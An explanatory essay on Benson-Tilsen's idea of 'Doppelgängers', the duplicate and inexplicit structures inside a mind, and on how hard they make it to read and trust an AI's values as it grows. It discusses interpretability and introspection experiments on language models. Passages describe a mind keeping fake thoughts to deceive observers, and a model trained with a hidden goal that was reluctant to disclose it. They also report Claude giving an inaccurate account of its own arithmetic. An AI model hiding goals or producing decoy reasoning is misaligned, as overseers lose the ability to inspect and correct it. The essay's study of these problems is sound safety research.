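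The two ways of inverting a linear map, by picturing it and by calculation, are also Doppelgängers if a person hasn't connected them. Suppose the person writes a program to do the calculation and runs it on a map that doubles widths and leaves heights alone. A bug makes the program return a matrix that triples widths. The person accepts this answer, though picturing it would show that more stretching can't undo a stretch. An observer who found and disabled the program would leave the person's ability to invert maps partly intact, since the person could still picture them.

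Benson-Tilsen argues that Doppelgängers require inexplicitness. If the mind had moved the work that the two elements share into a single element, an observer could predict or change all of it at once. Even a good index would help, provided the observer could read it, because finding one element would lead the observer to the other.

One of Benson-Tilsen's own examples also counts against the claim. A person may have one idea of a subject for press conferences and another for making decisions about it. If they keep the two apart on purpose, they know how the ideas are related, so nothing is inexplicit to them. The claim seems right for Doppelgängers that arise by accident but wrong for those that a mind maintains in order to deceive. The deliberate kind may be easier to detect, however. If a mind produces fake thoughts about coffee cups alongside its real ones, the two will share much of their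 structure, and a search for elements that carry the same information might find both.

Other Doppelgängers would be harder to find. A mind might compute how to move an object with a certain shape and density without ever linking the computation to its concept of a coffee cup. The relevant knowledge might be spread thinly over other skills, or the mind might rebuild it from simpler parts each time it is needed. In what the essay calls "crosshatch" Doppelgängers, two different sets of elements can each be combined to do overlapping work, although no single element has a twin, as when two programmers write the same function out of different building blocks. Benson-Tilsen expects that punishing a mind for thinking about a subject would, by default, lead it to develop Doppelgängers.

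### What a mind can and can't report

Benson-Tilsen uses the term "dark matter" for structure that an observer can tell is there but can't identify. For example, people listening to set theorists can follow some of their reasoning and check that their proofs are correct and not obvious. They can infer that intuitions guided the choice of concepts and conjectures, but they don't know what those intuitions are unless somebody like the philosopher Penelope Maddy distills them. Dark matter can't be fully inexplicit, because then it would have no visible effects. The example blurs a distinction, though, since an intuition could be hidden from listeners and still be quite available to the rest of the set theorist's mind.

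A mind can report honestly on an element, or lie about it, only if the element is explicit enough for the mind to access. An AI could therefore be completely honest and still leave out what an observer most needs to know. Benson-Tilsen adds that full honesty includes a tendency to make things more explicit, which would at least reduce these omissions over time.

Benson-Tilsen ends the essay by wishing for a mind without these problems. For each thing it understood, the mind would have one central element with one word attached. It would use that word whenever its thinking involved the thing, and the word would index exactly what the mind knew about it. Benson-Tilsen considers this improbable, mainly because of crosshatch Doppelgängers. If a mind can assemble the same understanding from different sets of parts, no single word marks every instance of that understanding.

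### The dispute over interpretability research

Doppelgängers are especially a problem for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks. Benson-Tilsen argued about this with several of the field's defenders in the LessWrong comments on yams, Jones and colleagues' *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024). Bloom, a commenter, had suggested that the field could work on problems closer to the hard part of alignment, such as identifying which concepts a system uses. Benson-Tilsen replied that this work, as researchers actually do it, is "pretty useless", because they look only where it is easy to look, for things they already recognize, and aren't trying to avoid Doppelgängers or deal with diasystemic novelty, which is novelty that cuts across many elements of a mind. Benson-Tilsen later allowed that the problem of eliciting an AI's latent knowledge, as stated,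 does address Doppelgängers, though perhaps none of the proposed solutions do.

The defenders had two good replies. A commenter whom Benson-Tilsen calls sname saw no reason why experiments couldn't address Doppelgängers, and proposed comparing the features learned by image models and language models, which would probably not match one to one. The field is small, sname argued, so a missing experiment may only mean that nobody has run it yet. Another commenter said that Doppelgängers were already a standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Asked how the field had responded to the criticism, this commenter knew of no clear progress but thought the field was heading in the right direction.

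Benson-Tilsen granted that work on simple cases could build skills and tools for harder ones, but distinguished addressing a problem from perhaps addressing it later. In the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, Benson-Tilsen predicted that interpretability methods applied to real minds would have some early successes, then stall, and stop working once a mind came up with concepts new to humanity. Benson-Tilsen also suggested a harder test, in which an interpreter would have to notice probabilistic reasoning developing inside a system as it learns gambling games and simple physics, before the system has made that reasoning explicit. sname wanted to see such research, while Benson-Tilsen preferred theory.

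Experiments soon supported the criticism of sparse autoencoders. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested features that seemed to represent a word's first letter, which is known for every word. Some failed to fire on words where they should have. Suppose one feature stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "snake". Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it can use one fewer if the "snake" feature also represents the first letter. An observer watching the "begins with S" feature would then miss the word "snake". Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't seem to be enough to fix this. One proposed remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, is based on the assumption that a small set of features will capture broad concepts perfectly. A commenter on *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for these tools by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues,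 argues that it doesn't. However, this splitting of a concept between features occurs in the autoencoder, which is the observer's instrument, so it doesn't show that the language model itself has two concepts.

### Experiments on language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 also bear on the dispute, although none was designed to test explicitness. Applying the concept to them goes beyond the essay, and Benson-Tilsen might object, since he doesn't consider language models to be minds.

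Some results suggest that models share elements across tasks more than someone worried about Doppelgängers would expect. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had been using a Doppelgänger of the Texas concept, the replacement should have made no difference. But this shows only which concept mattered for that question, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction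 of the computation even on short prompts.

A second example of sharing comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of one layer, to add plain numbers, days and months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the mechanism. The model represents a number by its positions on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 on all the circles in parallel:

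- On the circle for 2, the remainders 0 and 0 give 0.
- On the circle for 5, the remainders 3 and 1 give 4.
- On the circle for 10, the remainders 8 and 6 give 14, which leaves 4.

A larger circle, which represents remainders after division by 100, distinguishes 14 from 4, and the model converts 14 into February. When the researchers changed the sum on all the circles at once, the month in the answer also changed, but they had to amplify the activity to many times its natural strength.

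This addition mechanism is fairly explicit, since several kinds of task can use it, but using it doesn't guarantee good answers. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the model gets every month question right when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% over all sums up to 96. Additional training made the circles sharper, including training that used the circles themselves as the target. So researchers had read a structure inside the model well enough to help tune it. But Goodfire says its researchers wouldn't have found the mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers this way. As in Benson-Tilsen's comparison with the hash table, the researchers could read an unfamiliar method of adding because they already had the mathematics to recognize it.

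Other experiments compare what a model does with what it reports. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, Claude has two understandings of addition with little connection between them, much like the two ways of inverting a linear map. An observer who trusted Claude's explanation would not learn about the understanding it uses to add.

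The wrong explanation doesn't prove that the working method was unavailable to the process that produced the explanation. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, a model explains itself in a separate computation after it has answered. That computation may not use the real cause of the answer, or may use it without naming it. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so only examining the computation can distinguish them, or tell inexplicitness from concealment. Anthropic also describes a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found features related to the goal inside it.

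A more controlled approach is to put a known concept into a model and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and added the difference to its activity in a new conversation. They had told the model that someone might inject thoughts in this way. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. In these models, the injected concept was often available for detecting that something was wrong but not for naming it, and the models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

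Training and context can both make such reports more likely. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found no false alarms, and detection was strongest when models acted as the assistant character that developers train them to play after their initial training. They conclude that this later training largely brings out the ability.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an observer can read what a model doesn't report. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, then asked the model about the injection. By default it denied that anything had happened. But when they translated the activity of its intermediate layers into the words that activity favored, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing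 that AI introspection is possible raised the rate at which it reported injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The document seems to have made information already in the model available for its answers, which is explicitizing in Benson-Tilsen's sense.

The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The mutual information between the injected and recovered concepts rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If each concept was equally likely, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model went from about a fifth of the maximum to a third. The experiment supports the neuroscientist counterexample, since the researchers could find information inside the model that contradicted its answers. But they knew what to look for because they had chosen the nine concepts, and Benson-Tilsen expects an observer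 of a truly novel mind to lack that knowledge.

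## Relying on an AI's values as its mind grows

Someone who could read an AI's concepts would still want to know what the AI was going to do. The question behind most of Benson-Tilsen's essays is what in a mind determines its effects on the world, and whether people could set those effects. Benson-Tilsen asked it in the October 2022 essay on coherence and left it open. The everyday answer is that a mind's values determine its effects, since a more capable mind makes the world more like what it wants. But this answer is of little use until someone can say what values are and how to specify them.

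In *Fundamental question*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) rewords the question many times, which rules out some easy answers. One is that all of a mind's neurons or transistors, together with everything it encounters, determine its effects. This is true but useless to anyone who wants to change the effects, just as pointing to a whole computer doesn't help someone who asks where the addition happens. Another is to run the mind, see what it does to the world, adjust it and run it again. Unlimited trial and error would make an answer unnecessary, but people can't check even a list-sorting function on every possible list.

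Benson-Tilsen is looking for an element of a mind that would change the mind's ultimate effects if it were different. It should be small compared with the mind but outweigh everything else in it. People should be able to know that it has this role, and to set it in terms of what they care about. For an idealized agent, a utility function would qualify, because it scores every possible world and the agent brings about the world with the highest score. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023) calls such an element a "telopheme", or goal-sayer. Humans don't have one, he says, at least not yet, and other minds may never have one.

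The element also has to keep its role in a mind that grows mostly on its own. If people designed and governed every detail of a mind, they would control its effects, but the mind would have no creativity and be nearly useless to them.

### The plumber learns something new

In *the fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen argues that an observer who tracks only how a mind uses an element now will be surprised by how the mind uses it after growing. He knows that his plumber can fix a bad shutoff valve but can't soundproof a room, which is all a customer needs to know to decide when to call, even though he doesn't know how the valve repair works.

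Suppose the plumber then studies acoustics, a detail that is not in the essay. He already knows how pipes carry a knocking noise through a wall and how to seal the gaps around them, and now he can use this to quiet a room. The customer's once-accurate list of what he could do is now wrong. Hearing about the acoustics course wouldn't have been enough for the customer to correct it, because he doesn't know which parts of plumbing involve sound. This happens repeatedly in a mind that keeps growing. The plumber's knowledge was explicit enough for him to connect it to acoustics, but not for the customer to foresee the connection.

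Growth can also mislead an observer about elements that haven't changed. Gemini modelling works only while the observer's context matches the mind's, and learning can change the mind's context. For example, code behaves differently when someone rewrites a function it calls. Similarly, if a mind starts to reject contradictory sets of propositions, its acceptance of a sentence means more than it did before, even if the sentence is the same.

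Benson-Tilsen also mentions an agent that keeps its goal but changes its decision theory, the procedure by which it chooses actions. A standard puzzle shows how much this can matter. An agent stranded in the desert wants above all to live, but also wants to keep its money. A driver who can predict its behavior will rescue it only if it will pay on reaching town. If the agent considers only what each action will cause, it will see no reason to pay once in town, so the driver leaves it behind. If it follows whichever policy works out best overall, it will pay, so the driver rescues it. An observer who knew exactly what the agent wanted, but assumed it still used its old procedure, could predict its behavior wrongly.

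The observer may not notice such a change, because new structure tends to be inexplicit at first. They would then keep trusting a twin that had stopped working. The risk is greater if the AI learns quickly, since no human mind's context shifts that fast.

All this makes a growing mind's *abilities* hard to foresee. But the customer can still expect the plumber who has studied acoustics to turn up, do the job and not rob the house, because that expectation never depended on an understanding of plumbing. So the argument is much more worrying if a mind's values change along with its understanding.

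### Friendship, blueberries and parliament

Benson-Tilsen thinks an AI's values might change as its mind grows. There may be no clean separation of values from understanding, especially before a mind has settled on pursuing a fixed kind of world. In that case the mind's values would be as alien, changeable and inexplicit as the rest of its thinking. A commenter on his post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* suggests that an AI that keeps learning might conclude that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to some artificial minds. If its goal were to protect humans, the AI could begin protecting something else even though the wording of the goal stayed the same.

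Watching the AI's behavior might not reveal the problem. Agents with very different ultimate goals have reasons to pursue many of the same subgoals, such as gaining knowledge. Benson-Tilsen points out that these shared subgoals could hide what an AI ultimately wants, and even whether it has ultimate goals of its own or is only serving people.

The 2023 essay does little to support its cautious claim that "there may be no clean separation". Benson-Tilsen argued more fully in *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), where he asks whether values are "essentially diasystemic", meaning that they necessarily run through the rest of the mind and cut across its other elements. He deliberately leaves "values" undefined because he expects the concept to change as people study it, so he describes the proposal as a family of claims. His earlier essay *Human wanting* (2023) gives a reason for this. Our ideas of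 wanting come from familiarity with humans, and we may need new ones to see what kind of wanting could govern a strongly growing mind.

His best example is friendship. People notice a friend on the street more easily than someone they barely know, and if the two have drifted apart, noticing can bring the friendship back. An activity that is better with the friend brings the friend to mind. Each of these habits helps to keep the others going. If someone deleted everything a person merely knows about their friend, the person might still feel a moment of warmth on seeing them, but the feeling could quickly fade with no shared habits for it to revive. So the caring doesn't seem to be stored separately from the knowledge.

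Benson-Tilsen asks whether human values are diasystemic only because of how humans came about, and whether a more cleanly built mind would keep its values separate. He answers "Maybe!" and claims only that human values are diasystemic at present. Even that is partly temporary, since a trusted note saying that so-and-so is a good friend could express the value on its own, and would specify it somewhat better than scattered habits do.

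The blueberry example is meant to show that part of the claim might hold for any mind. When Benson-Tilsen picks up blueberries, the circuits that control his hands depend on the shape of the hands, and his visual system has learned to bring blueberries to his attention. He answers the objection that these are only tools of some deeper preference by arguing that he can't like blueberries without being able to refer to them, and can't refer to them without some way to investigate the world. So his hands, or something else in their role, help make it true that he values blueberries.

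The words "or something else" weaken the argument considerably, because if different hands would do just as well, an observer can ignore the details of the hands and ask only whether the mind can pick out blueberries. A value can also need something that isn't part of it, as a lamp needs a power station. But the example still shows that a goal has no effect until the rest of the mind connects it to things in the world. Those connections can change as the mind learns, which is how the goal of protecting humans went wrong.

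A value can be open to anything new and still be quite separate from the elements it governs. Benson-Tilsen's example is parliamentary government. People who value it want to settle questions by debate and agreed rules, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. He says that this value isn't really diasystemic, and compares it to a table that touches everything resting on it without being spread through any of those things. He calls it "transsystemic" because it points from inside the mind to things the mind hasn't encountered. The example undercuts a general argument he was building: values require reference, reference has to be open to novelty, and whatever is open in this way might have to be diasystemic.

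But such a value can be separate and explicit and still be hard to rely on, because it may be hard to predict or may not last. Someone could read every rule of a parliament and still not know what it will decide about a new technology. They might have to simulate the whole debate to find out in advance. The parliament could also lose its power to people who use a technology it doesn't understand. Even banning a new way of thinking would require police who understood it well enough to recognize it.

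Benson-Tilsen adds that some values change other values by interpreting the mind they belong to. For example, a person might conclude that God gave them a voice so that they could sing. They then value singing, which gives a new purpose to a voice they had used only for speaking. If a mind interprets many of its elements like this, the resulting values will cut across all of them. One of his examples is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction. A corrigible AI would regard its plans, and its own judgment that they are good, as possibly flawed results of people's attempt to build it. So designers who made an AI corrigible might also have given it a source of diasystemic values.

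### Does spread out mean inexplicit?

An AI's values could be spread through its mind and still be explicit. Benson-Tilsen himself distinguishes being diasystemic, or spread through a mind, from being inexplicit, since Bayesian epistemology can be both diasystemic and explicit. He says only that diasystemic novelty tends to be inexplicit, perhaps because it is bigger and because, like water to a fish, it is so pervasive that it is hard to notice.

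Benson-Tilsen explains this tendency by saying that new elements don't fit existing connections and are hard to adjust "at first". That explanation applies less well to a value that a mind has had for years. Most people can say who their friends are, ask whether a friendship is good for them, and decide to end it, even though they couldn't list all the habits that make up the friendship. So the friendship as a whole can be fairly explicit while many of its parts aren't. The inexplicit parts still matter, since someone who has decided to end a friendship may keep looking for the friend's face in a crowd.

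Benson-Tilsen goes further in a note he later added to the telopheme essay. When someone's understanding of the world changes, they may have to decide what their old goals now mean, and they may have preferences about how to decide. He finds it plausible that such preferences are "essentially inexplicit", since they call on the whole mind, and says that if they are, the idea of a telopheme is "just confused". But the parliament also counts against the step from calling on the whole mind to being inexplicit, because anyone can read its rules even though they call on every member.

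### Knowing the outcome without the details

An observer can sometimes predict where a mind will end up without following its thoughts. In Benson-Tilsen's example, a spectator can't foresee the insights that may change chess champion Garry Kasparov's view of a position, but can still guess that he will win. A perfect chess program searches a vast number of positions, yet we can tell that it would win from any winning position and have no other effect on the world, provided the opponent isn't trying to cause one. Benson-Tilsen also notes that we can know a theorem prover's conclusions follow from its axioms without knowing what the conclusions are.

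The most important case for AI is an agent that people correctly understand as wanting X and nothing else. It may learn things that no human understands and use its old skills in ways nobody foresaw, but it will direct all of this toward X. If people knew this about an AI, they could largely set aside the problems of reading its concepts.

In the best of these examples, the observer knows what the system is selecting for and that nothing else influences the selection. Kasparov meets the second condition only within the game. A spectator who knows that he plays to win still doesn't know what he would do if somebody offered him money to lose. For an AI, the second condition is the difficult one. Benson-Tilsen refers to the "X-and-only-X problem", in which people can check that a result has the property X but not that the system optimized it for X alone. For example, an engineer can test whether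 a bridge design carries the required load much more easily than whether the designer also built in some subtle flaw.

People would also have to express X in terms that mean the same thing to the AI, and Benson-Tilsen calls it a "big if" whether such a translation is available. The reply from prediction therefore greatly reduces the need for explicitness without removing it. An observer would have to understand the goal and whatever makes the rest of the mind serve it, but could leave most of the mind unexamined.

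The goal would also have to last. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge that involves deep change. During this change, strong goal-pursuits act on everything in the mind, so a property lasts only if something maintains it. Anyone who wants an AI to keep the property of not killing all humans has to know what would maintain it.

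One commenter found the argument too unclear to analyze, especially the steps about deep change and the forces it brings. Another doubted that an extremely capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen guessed in reply that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects does become stable in some important senses, but he expects the structure that people now think of as the core to be overturned. This position is milder than the original post suggests, though a goal that becomes stable only after all that change may not be the one people chose.

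A third commenter proposed that humans could stay in charge of how the AI updates its goals and beliefs, and thought that much current alignment work tacitly assumes this. In the telopheme essay's terms, if a person can modify a mind however they like, then what keeps the mind's goal in force extends across both the mind and the person. Benson-Tilsen says that an explanation has to cover how the goal survives the person's scrutiny. Humans would again have much less to understand than the whole mind, but the AI would have to keep accepting correction as it grew.

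### Building one mind that people can understand

Designers can also choose which mind they have to understand. The LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* argues that researchers should concentrate on particular confusions that matter for safety, such as how to build a powerful system whose knowledge people can read. In a 2026 comment exchange, its author objected to Benson-Tilsen's claim that it is "out of order" to design a mind with specifiable effects before understanding how the effects of minds in general are determined. The author replied that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to verify whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, people can write programs that they can verify without being able to verify arbitrary programs.

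The list-sorting function that Benson-Tilsen used to show the limits of checking also illustrates the objection. One such program splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items at the front. A list of one item is already sorted, and merging two sorted lists this way gives a sorted list. The program therefore sorts lists of two items, then lists of three or four, and so on for every length. This proves the program correct without testing every list, even though no general method exists for deciding whether any given program sorts correctly.

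Benson-Tilsen conceded that people may not need to understand all or most minds, and said his essay was mistaken or unclear if it implied otherwise. After rereading the passage, he largely stood by it as part of working through a tension between two points. People need to design only one mind that works, but they can't do that without understanding minds somewhat more generally. He said he didn't know how much more generally.

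The poster also doubted that there is a clean general answer to what determines a mind's effects, and compared the question to asking what determines the course of an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen agreed that there may not be a fully general answer but rejected the comparison, because an agent can aim itself, at least to a large degree, while an ecosystem doesn't pull itself back on course after a disturbance. He gave an example of a value that could survive growth: he thinks he could permanently decide never to torture a person pointlessly, however much he changed himself in other ways. That value is also easy to state, so it counts against any strong claim that a growing mind's values must be inexplicit.

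The objection works against the demand to understand minds in general, but the sorting program is an easy case because it doesn't change after its author writes it. The poster acknowledged that even agents built on well-understood theory tend to become opaque as they run, but saw this as a problem of communication rather than agency, and so thought researchers could study it directly. Benson-Tilsen thought it would be hard to understand anything important in a mind that way, because without a broader understanding researchers can't tell which elements of the mind will survive when it changes itself.

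If designers can choose the mind, his "Maybe!" about cleanly built minds matters more. They would only need to build one mind that keeps its values apart from its understanding as it learns, not show that minds in general do. Neither side of the exchange described how to build such a mind. The poster added that self-improving systems derived from theory tend to be less practical than cruder machine-learning methods, so the first very capable AI may not have been designed to be understood.
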